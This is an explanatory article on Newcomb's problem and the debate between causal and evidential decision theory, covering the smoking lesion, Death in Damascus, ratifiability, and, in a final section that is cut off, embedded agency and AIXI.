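# Newcomb's problem and embedded agency: decision theory when the environment contains a predictor of the agent

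## What is Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised it. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, and in 1969 published the essay that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner introduced it to a much larger audience in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. The problem matters because two principles of choice that nearly everyone relies on in ordinary life lead to opposite choices in it, and philosophers still disagree about which to drop.

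An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a Predictor forecast which the agent would choose, and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and also knows that the Predictor has an excellent record of predicting this choice and will not touch the boxes again.

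| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, both boxes were opaque. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one transparent because this is easier to explain and doesn't change the problem's structure, and most recent authors do the same. Nozick suggested imagining the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the Predictor is an alien called Omega that has played the game 67 times and never been wrong. The Predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to leave the choice to a coin or some other random event.

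*Utility* is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A *prior* is the probability an agent gives to something before it takes in a piece of evidence. A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A supposing B is true. An agent that learns B ordinarily moves from its prior for A to P(A | B).

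An *act* is one thing done on one occasion, such as taking an umbrella this morning. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive, such as taking the umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leaving it otherwise. In the problem as stated here, the agent sees nothing beforehand that could affect its choice, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act, but the two differ when the agent observes something first.

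### The argument from dominance

One option dominates another when it turns out better in every state of the world the agent must consider. Each column of the table is one such state. If the opaque box contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either state, so it dominates one-boxing, and the agent does not need to know which state it is in.

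Probabilities make no difference to this, provided the agent uses the same ones for both options. Let q be the probability that the million is there, and measure utility in dollars. Then:

- expected utility of two-boxing = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000
- expected utility of one-boxing = 1,000,000q

The gap is 1,000 whatever q may be.

The argument for taking both boxes gets most of its force from the order of events. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In a Slate essay written on Nozick's death, the boxes have glass backs and the agent's wife sits across the table. She can see what is in each box and, whatever she sees, she wants her husband to take both. Nozick had used a similar observer, who has been staring into the opaque box for a week, to answer a physicist who proposed that the box might be neither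 full nor empty until somebody opened it. A one-boxer therefore has to explain why the agent should go against the wishes of a friend who knows more and wants only what is good for the agent.

Two-boxers fully expect to get only $1,000. They still think taking both boxes is the best choice because, on their view, an agent who finds an empty box was never in a position to get more. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the Predictor. They objected that the Predictor would have foreseen that the dominance argument would convince the agent, who would go home with $1,000. Nozick went through the letters for a second column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (March 1974), and replied there that this objection makes things too simple. Several two-boxers lamented that rational people would do worse at this game than irrational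 ones, but still recommended taking both boxes.

### The argument from expected utility

The one-boxer rejects the single q. An agent that supposes it will one-box should think the million is very probably there, and an agent that supposes it will two-box should think the box is very probably empty. So each option needs its own probability. Write a for P(Predictor expected one-boxing | agent one-boxes) and b for P(Predictor expected one-boxing | agent two-boxes). Then:

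- expected utility of one-boxing = 1,000,000a
- expected utility of two-boxing = 1,000,000b + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever a − b is greater than 0.001. If the Predictor is right with the same probability p whichever option the agent takes, then a = p and b = 1 − p. The condition becomes 2p − 1 > 0.001, so the threshold is p = 0.5005, barely better than chance. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this figure and saw no further difficulty.

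When the predictor is accurate, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff than two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright calculate the payoffs for a predictor that is 90 percent accurate. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. At 99 percent the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. Among people who have played against such a predictor, nearly all the one-boxers have won the $1,000,000 and almost none of the two-boxers have.

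The exact threshold assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Someone who values the second half-million dollars less than the first would have a different cutoff. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers might disagree only because they value money differently. Nozick replied that two people can make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, which is how we measure the value they place on money, and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

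A predictor's track record is also different from the pair of numbers a and b. The one-boxer's argument needs a Predictor whose forecasts differ between those who will one-box and those who will two-box, and a predictor can often be right without meeting that condition. As Slate observed, the readers of *Scientific American* favoured one-boxing by about five to two, so anyone could be right about them about 70 percent of the time by always predicting one-boxing. But that predictor would have put the million in the box for everyone, so a and b would both be 1, and the expected-utility calculation itself would recommend taking both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright describe the opposite extreme, a predictor that has never been wrong because it has no million to give. The person who hands over the opaque box tells every player this, and every player sensibly takes the $1,000.

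### Which probabilities belong in the calculation?

The two pairs of formulas are the same except that one uses q twice where the other uses a and b. The dispute is mainly about whether the probability that the box is full should be allowed to vary with the option under consideration.

In many decisions, the dominant act is clearly the wrong choice because the probabilities of the states depend on the act. Suppose one act yields 10 in good conditions and 4 in bad, and another yields 8 and 3. The first act dominates because it yields more in either condition. But if conditions will be good with probability 0.1 when the agent takes the first act and 0.9 when it takes the second, the first has an expected value of 4.6 and the second 7.5, so choosing the first would be a mistake. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory for such cases, in which each act has its own probabilities for the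 states of the world. The older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage assigned probabilities to the states alone. Jeffrey's theory gives the one-boxer a principled reply to the dominance argument, which is that dominance is reliable only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that otherwise the agent should calculate with conditional probabilities.

Nozick formulated that reply in 1969 and then rejected it, using an example. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease and would certainly have passed on the gene for it, while T did not carry the gene. The gene also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer to be a scholar. If he reasons with conditional probabilities, he takes up baseball, because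 choosing scholarship would make it likely that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change that fact. Nozick concluded that only influence over the state of the world gives a reason to set dominance aside, and he held that the choice in Newcomb's problem has no such influence.

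The example is strong, but Nozick was careful about how much it could prove. You can't settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one and challenging the other side to find the difference, since whatever makes the first case hard may also change the right answer. He held the one-boxers to the same standard. One correspondent had written that Newcomb's problem is "isomorphic with" a game in which the human moves first and openly. If so, one-boxing is obviously right, but the correspondent still had to explain why the answer isn't obvious in Newcomb's version.

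Another way out is to claim that the choice influences the prediction backwards in time. Newcomb thought this claim would run into difficulty if the Predictor wrote down an expression for a whole number and the million were payable only if that number was prime, because surely no choice of boxes can make a number prime. Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could reply that the choice affects which expression the Predictor wrote, and that the expression determines whether the number is prime. Most later writers stipulate that the choice has no influence on the prediction, which makes the problem harder.

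### How people answer

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer perfectly clear, but that they "divide almost evenly" over what it was. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the most recent large survey of professional opinion, which covered around 2,000 philosophers in 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered this question, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent towards one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two-boxing much more strongly, by 73 percent to 21 percent (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). That is only about 35 people against 10, so the exact margin is not very reliable, though the direction is clear enough.

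People outside philosophy have more often favored one box. Of the first 148 letters that reached *Scientific American*, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, and most of the rest held that the set-up was impossible or inconsistent. These were self-selected readers who had just read both arguments. Results in controlled studies depend heavily on how the experimenters present the problem. In the first experiment of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84.8 percent of 99 participants one-boxed. In the second, 66.3 percent of 92 two-boxed. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information before the game show begins. It also quizzed participants on what they would win if the machine was wrong, while the first had asked only about correct predictions. The investigators attribute most of the difference to those extra questions. That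 is plausible, but they changed the wording, the quiz and the recruitment platform at the same time, and in both experiments they excluded more than two-thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding.

The swing does fit an explanation that Schmidtz and Wright offered earlier. In their view, many one-boxers have been told that their choice cannot affect the contents of the box, but with a million dollars at stake they don't quite believe it. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew the choice had no influence, and only the opaque one if they could not rule influence out. This uncertainty probably explains many of the general public's answers, but it is less helpful in explaining why some philosophers fully accept the stipulation and still one-box.

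Nozick moved from a weak preference for two-boxing to the view that both arguments deserve some weight. He had noticed that convinced two-boxers will leave the transparent box behind if it holds only $1, and that most one-boxers will take both boxes if it holds $900,000. The significance of the one-boxers' switch depends on the Predictor's accuracy. At 90 percent accuracy, two-boxing has the higher expected utility once the transparent box holds more than $800,000, so a one-boxer who switches at $900,000 is still maximizing expected utility. If the Predictor is right more than 95 percent of the time, one-boxing has the higher expected utility even at $900,000, and switching shows some doubt about the principle of maximizing it.

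### A Predictor that responds to the decision

How someone decides whether to carry an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, the man with the unknown father was born with or without the gene, and his deliberations about baseball can't change that. Nozick conceded that his example "may seem to lack" a kind of self-reference present in Newcomb's problem, where the thing the agent is uncertain about depends on a forecast of the decision it is trying to make.

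The Predictor forecasts how the agent reaches a choice as well as the choice itself. Several of Gardner's correspondents planned to settle firmly on one box while the Predictor was still watching and then change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the Predictor, since a good one would foresee the change of mind too. The rule about coins also concerns how the agent chooses, because it penalises deciding by coin toss whatever the coin shows.

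Newcomb's problem can arise without an alien. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, lists monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas as places where realistic versions might occur. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With suitable payoffs, an agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect, $1,001,000 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These are the four figures in the table above. If the other player thinks very much as the agent does, any reasoning that leads the agent to defect is probably leading the other player to defect too, although neither can influence the other and no one has made a prediction.

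## How do causal and evidential decision theory answer it?

Jeffrey's theory, in which each act has its own probabilities for the states of the world, now goes by the name of *evidential decision theory* (EDT). Its rival, *causal decision theory* (CDT), grew out of Newcomb's problem itself. In May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had just come across Nozick's essay, and he wrote to David Lewis, later a leading defender of two-boxing, with a suggestion for dealing with it. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, kept the rule of maximizing expected utility and changed the probabilities that go into it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a paper of 1978 and distinguished the two theories, which use these formulas:

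- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states S of the world, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. A > S stands for the claim that S would hold if the agent did A, whether or not it does. Such a claim is called a *counterfactual*.

The first formula gives the one-boxer's calculation already described. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an expected utility of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing when the agent is 95 percent confident that the Predictor is right. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box.

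The second formula requires the probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box, and the probability that it would be there if the agent took both. The agent's choice has no influence on the prediction, so both equal q, the unconditional probability that the million is there. Two-boxing therefore has an expected value $1,000 higher, as before. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, and the expected-utility calculation now agrees with the dominance argument.

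Stalnaker proposed the change because an act can be evidence for a good state without helping to bring it about. He thought "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. He also accepted that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and that they should have bet the other way if they had taken one box. He saw nothing for them to regret, because choosing differently would have changed only the fair odds.

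CDT requires care in defining the states. Suppose the columns of the table read "Predictor right" and "Predictor wrong", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Using these probabilities for both acts gives 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing, which is EDT's answer. A causal theorist would object that the agent's choice helps determine whether the Predictor is right. If the forecast was one-boxing, the agent makes it correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking two. Lewis avoided this problem by using only states that specify how everything the agent cares about depends causally on its acts, which he called dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and the choice has no causal effect on which is true.

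Gibbard and Harper described V, which evidential decision theory maximizes, as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and U, which causal decision theory maximizes, as a measure of how well the act serves the agent's goals. Jeffrey built evidential decision theory, but according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by Ellery Eells, he thought causal decision theory gave the right answer.

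### "Why ain't you rich?"

Suppose 200 people play against a Predictor that is right 95 percent of the time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 one-boxers** | 95 win $1,000,000 | 5 win nothing | $950,000 |
| **100 two-boxers** | 5 win $1,001,000 | 95 win $1,000 | $51,000 |

One-boxers point to the last column and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Bad luck can't explain the result, because everyone expected it, including the two-boxers.

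David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The money was already absent when they chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had likewise concluded that a good predictor who rewards the people it expects to be irrational will make irrational people rich. On this view the fair comparison is between people who faced the same boxes, and in each of the first two columns the two-boxers did $1,000 better. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the case to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than those in economy but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich.

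The two cases differ because nobody hands out wealth according to a forecast of which seat a traveller will book, whereas the Predictor fills the box according to how it expects the agent to choose. An agent facing an empty box still can't get the million. But the agents' unequal opportunities result from their ways of choosing, whose merits are in dispute, so two-boxers can't dismiss the inequality as an accident of birth.

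Lewis concluded with regret that one-boxers didn't have to accept his moral. He imagined a Predictor that announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. This game is impossible because, once the agent believes the announcement, whichever choice indicates that the million is there has the higher evidential expected utility and is therefore rational by that standard. So a Predictor can openly arrange for people to miss a fortune by following CDT, but not by following EDT. Lewis called the result a standoff. A one-boxer may fairly see an advantage in it, but a two-boxer who doubts that foreseeable winnings measure rationality has no reason to concede.

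James Joyce, a defender of CDT, discusses a taunt that two-boxers can use against one-boxers. Rachel, who took both boxes, asks Irene why she left $1,000 behind, and Irene responds by asking why Rachel isn't rich. Joyce calls this answer "nonresponsive", since Rachel knows why she isn't rich and was asking why Irene didn't take the $1,000. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that Irene can borrow Lewis's reply. If Rachel asks why Irene isn't even richer, Irene can say that $1,001,000 is reserved for people who choose irrationally, and that even they seldom get it.

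Adam Bales also argues in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute over CDT. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to keep some connection between rationality and money by measuring the wealth people create over the long run instead of the wealth they end up with. By that measure, a two-boxer creates $1,000 in every game, however poor the opportunities were.

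If the Predictor is never wrong, every player receives either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Some philosophers conclude that the agent is simply choosing between those two amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* disagrees, because an agent that takes one box still would have done better by taking both. The case for two-boxing then has to rest entirely on the counterfactual that a one-boxer would have received $1,001,000, although no player ever receives that amount.

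### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns about the game a week before the Predictor examines the agent. It expects to take both boxes, so its expected winnings are $51,000. Someone now offers it a contract with a $2,000 penalty for two-boxing. If it signs, it will take one box, and the Predictor will probably foresee this, so its expected winnings rise to $950,000. Signing happens before the forecast and helps to cause it, so under CDT the whole gain counts in favor of signing, and the agent should be willing to pay up to $899,000 for the contract.

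An hour after the Predictor has filled the boxes, the CDT agent wouldn't sign the same contract even if it were free. If it had signed earlier, it would now pay up to $1,000 to get out of the contract. An EDT agent doesn't need the contract in this game, since it will take one box anyway.

Defenders of CDT generally accept that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the Predictor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational, because training oneself affects the prediction and the later choice doesn't. On this view, a person who failed to prepare made a mistake, but taking both boxes is still their best response afterward. For the same reason, Newcomb's problem has to give the agent time to deliberate after the boxes are filled. Anything it thinks before then might influence the prediction,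 in which case CDT and EDT need not disagree.

I find no contradiction in this defence, but it has a price.

A follower of CDT who has committed in advance to taking only the opaque box will make a choice that is irrational according to CDT. Someone who learns of the game only after the prediction cannot commit in advance, so following CDT gets them only the $1,000.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT uses a medical example. When evidence linking smoking to cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. They were wrong, but the objection imagines an agent who is sure they were right. Philosophers often replace the gene with a brain lesion, so the case is called the smoking lesion.

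Let smoking be worth 1 to the agent and cancer cost it 10. Let the probability of cancer be 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it doesn't. These are the figures in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. EDT then gives:

- smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So EDT appears to recommend abstaining. But abstaining can't remove the gene; it only lets the agent avoid some bad news. If c is the agent's overall probability of getting cancer, CDT assigns smoking an expected utility of 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so it favors smoking by 1. The case has the same structure as Nozick's story of the would-be scholar, and most people find CDT's answer much easier to accept here than in Newcomb's problem.

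CDT doesn't require the agent to know what causes what. Stalnaker's letter describes a man who thinks it equally likely that a gene explains the correlation and that smoking causes cancer. With the numbers above, suppose smoking raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8 if the causal explanation is true. The man should then stop if he gives that explanation a probability above one in six, because at one in six the expected harm, 6 × 1/6, equals the pleasure of smoking.

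Eells defended EDT by asking how the gene makes people smoke. If it works by giving them a craving, an agent can notice whether it has the craving before it decides. Here is an invented population of 1,600 people with the same overall rates of cancer as before, 80 percent among smokers and 20 percent among the rest:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| **Craving** | 700 people, 630 with cancer | 100 people, 90 with cancer |
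| **No craving** | 100 people, 10 with cancer | 700 people, 70 with cancer |

The rate is 90 percent among people with the craving and 10 percent among people without it, whether or not they smoke. An agent that knows which row it belongs to learns nothing more about its health from its own decision, so EDT now favours smoking by 1 in both rows. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable feeling it relies on.

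Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the Predictor's forecast. If the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its choice should give it no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing. An evidentialist who endorses both smoking and one-boxing therefore needs to explain why the defence works only for smoking.

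Lewis and others objected to the tickle defense on the grounds that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know them and still not know the mechanism that turns them into a choice. A Predictor could know more about that mechanism than the agent does. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules out a tickle by defining the problem so that, given the choice, nothing the agent knows, including how its deliberation is going, should change the probability that the forecast is correct.

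Eells later offered a version of the tickle defence in which the agent keeps learning about itself as it deliberates. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends a model of this kind against earlier work that used such models to attack the tickle defence. He calls his proposal modest and accepts that causal and evidential decision theory may still disagree when the Predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

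A critic of EDT can block the tickle defence by supposing that the lesion works without any feeling, and that the correlation holds even among people who abstain because of EDT. But then people who abstain for that reason get cancer less often than those who don't. This makes the example another Newcomb's problem, and smoking is less obviously the right choice. The remaining objection is Howard Sobel's, that even where the tickle defence gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason.

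Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty for EDT. Suppose someone threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. Once it knows the contents, an agent that follows EDT will take both boxes, and the Predictor has probably foreseen that. The agent therefore expects about $51,000 if it looks and $950,000 if it doesn't, so it pays $100,000 to avoid free information. This is at least as awkward as CDT's willingness to pay for a contract, because the contents of the box are already fixed when the EDT agent pays.

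### Death in Damascus

Under CDT, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, however confident the agent becomes about its choice. Gibbard and Harper discussed a story in which CDT's recommendation changes with that confidence. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides through the night to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, since their appointment was in Aleppo.

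To make this a decision problem, suppose Death has already predicted where the man will be and is right 90 percent of the time. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. If p is the probability that Death will be in Aleppo, then by CDT:

- going to Aleppo = 1 − p
- staying in Damascus = p

If the man starts with p = 0.3, Aleppo looks better. But as he becomes sure that he will go to Aleppo, he should also become 90 percent sure that Death will be there. Aleppo is then worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9. If he switches to Damascus, the same reasoning favors Aleppo. EDT avoids this problem because it values each town at 0.1 from the start, so even the price of a horse would be enough to decide between them.

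A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent that is sure it will make that choice. Jeffrey added this condition to his theory so that it would recommend two-boxing. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will take one box should think the million is there, and would then do better by taking both. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will take both should think the opaque box is empty, and would still rather take both and get the $1,000.

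Pruss (2025) proposes a rule close to this one. An option is permissible if CDT would allow it after the agent updates its causal beliefs on the supposition that it chooses that option. The rule recommends two-boxing, and it allows either option when the agent would be glad of whichever it chose. In Death in Damascus neither town is ratifiable, and Pruss accepts that his rule sometimes permits no option.

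Ratifiability can also favour an option that pays less. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent must choose one of three boxes, whose contents in pounds depend on what a very good predictor expected:

| | Expected red | Expected green | Expected transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take red** | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| **Take green** | 130 | 70 | 100 |
| **Take transparent** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

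An agent sure it will take red would prefer green, and an agent sure it will take green would prefer the transparent box. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100, whereas people who take red nearly always get £120.

*Deliberational* versions of CDT let the agent's probabilities change as it leans towards one option or another, and look for a point where they stop changing. Skyrms developed the mathematics. In Death in Damascus the process stops at p = 0.5, where the towns are equally good and the man is equally inclined towards each. In the three-box example, an agent that begins with equal probabilities ends up favouring red over green by two to one. By CDT's calculation, the red and green boxes are then worth £110 each and the transparent box £100. Brad Armendt argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that, with this addition, unstable problems cause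 no difficulty for CDT.

This may be little comfort to the man in Damascus, because when he finally sets out for one town, he will again be 90 percent sure of meeting Death there. On his blog, Schwarz describes a version in which Death is right only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if his deliberation leaves him undecided. He should surely pick a town and take his 40 percent chance of surviving, even though neither town is ratifiable.

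A decision theory's advice could instead be independent of what the agent expects to do. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind satisfies Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, roughly, an agent that would prefer an option whether or not some event occurred should also prefer it without knowing whether the event occurred. The case for two-boxing follows a very similar pattern, so a causal theorist would be uncomfortable giving up the principle. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon explores risk aversion as a partial answer but still describes the causalist's response to pure instability as an open problem.

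### Can the two theories be reconciled?

Huw Price thinks the disagreement comes from a mistaken idea of what causation is. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, start from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can discover no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the story into a Newcomb problem because the envelope already holds a bill or it doesn't, and staying silent saves twopence either way.

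They then ask the causal theorist how we know that the word doesn't cause the absence of a bill. One answer is that causes never come after their effects. But the theorist must then explain why an agent should care about causation in that sense when ignoring it reliably pays. The other answer, the *subjectivist* view that Price and Liu prefer, is that A causes B only if doing A is a rational way to get B. On this view we can't use causation to decide whether one-boxing is rational, because we have to decide what is rational first. If one-boxing is rational, we may say that it causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends it too.

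The proposal doesn't treat every correlation as causal. People who give up smoking to make it less likely that they have the gene get cancer just as often as they otherwise would have, so Price and Liu count abstaining as ineffective. They count one-boxing as effective because one-boxers do get rich.

Price and Liu compare causation with chance. Lewis held that an agent should normally match its degree of belief in an event to the event's known chance, but he made an exception for someone with a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows a fair coin landing tails, it would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Price and Liu see the two-boxer as similarly insisting on the usual rule where it is no longer useful.

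A two-boxer can reply by appealing to the observer who sees into the box. If she sees the million, it is hard to believe that the box would have been empty had the agent taken both boxes. Price and Liu say that this counterfactual is part of what is in dispute, but they need the reader to give up a very ordinary way of thinking about objects already in place. Bourne and Caddick Bourne also resist Price's conclusions about agents with knowledge of the future. They think a two-boxer's situation can be absurd without the choice being irrational, and that Price treats the absurdity as irrationality.

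Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, finds a closer connection between the two theories' formulas. Once an agent learns that it has done A, its probability for "if I did A, S would hold" becomes P(S | A), the probability that EDT uses before the act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has just taken one box is 95 percent confident that the million would be there if it took one box, while an agent that has just taken both is only 5 percent confident that the million would be there if it took both. Comparing these two figures leads to one-boxing. A causal theorist can still insist on comparing the acts using a single set of beliefs, and under any such set two-boxing is $1,000 better. The lemma makes it harder to justify using the agent's beliefs before the act for this comparison, especially in problems such as Death in Damascus, where CDT's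 advice changes with those beliefs.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes an alternative to both theories. He thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT, while some examples by Arif Ahmed, a prominent evidentialist, support EDT. Under his alternative, an agent evaluates an act by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent does the act and everything causally unaffected by its decision is as it actually is.

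### How the Predictor works

Most participants in this debate don't specify how the Predictor makes its forecasts, but Neal, a statistician, argues that the method matters. EDT and CDT disagree even when the Predictor is only slightly better than chance, because EDT still recommends one-boxing. Neal describes modest predictors that people could build today from statistical patterns in how different kinds of people choose, and argues that taking both boxes is clearly right against them. This is a useful reply to philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction, but it is less likely to persuade a committed one-boxer, who can accept the mechanism and still ask why two-boxers do worse.

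Neal argues that a nearly perfect Predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too. An agent deciding what to do couldn't tell whether it was the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Taking one box instead of both gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original, for an average gain of $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and would do so even if the agent thought there was only a 1 in 500 chance that it was the simulation. When the simulations are unreliable and the Predictor runs several, Neal finds that the agent may do best by choosing at random.

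The calculation assumes that the simulation cares about the original's winnings as if they were its own, and that the agent takes seriously the possibility that it is inside the Predictor. Someone who rejects either assumption, or who thinks a Predictor could be nearly perfect without running a conscious copy, still faces the original disagreement.

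## Why does a predictor not fit the usual model of an agent?

CDT and EDT use different probabilities but share a model of choice. The agent has a list of acts, each of which leads to outcomes, and it picks the act with the best prospects. It computes arg max f(a), the act a at which f is highest, where the function f stands for the environment. An agent that has f doesn't need to know anything about itself, because everything it cares about is in the values of f.

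Savage's theory of decision, which economists still treat as the standard one, defines an act as a function that gives an outcome for every state of the world (Herrmann 2023, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*). The agent must rank every possible function, so with ten states and ten outcomes, it must rank ten billion acts. One such act brings nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. Jeffrey objected that anyone who believed this act was available would first have to rethink the causes of both war and weather. Savage's theory can't represent that rethinking, because the agent's beliefs don't cover which acts are available to it.

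### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can change or copy him.

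Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, smaller than it and made of the same material. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and since she will perform only one act, it isn't obvious what it means for that act to be better than the acts she doesn't perform. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*.

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI acts and then receives an observation o and a reward r. It treats every computer program q as a hypothesis about its environment and gives a program of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weight w of a possible history is the total weight of the programs that would produce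 its observations and rewards if they received its acts as input. If m is the last step, AIXI chooses its act at step k like this:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that could come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. AIXI first works out the best last action for every history that could precede it, then the best second-to-last action given that the last one will be chosen well, and so on back to the present.

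The programs that AIXI uses to model its environment take its acts as input and don't have to generate them. Every environment AIXI considers is computable, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation exactly, so AIXI never considers a world that contains itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. Its acts depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

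### What the Predictor changes

To apply arg max to Newcomb's problem, the agent needs a function from acts to money, and there are two candidates. One holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, as CDT does, and the other lets them vary with the act, as EDT does. Alexei never has to choose between two such functions, because what happens in his game depends only on the buttons he presses, not on how he decides to press them.

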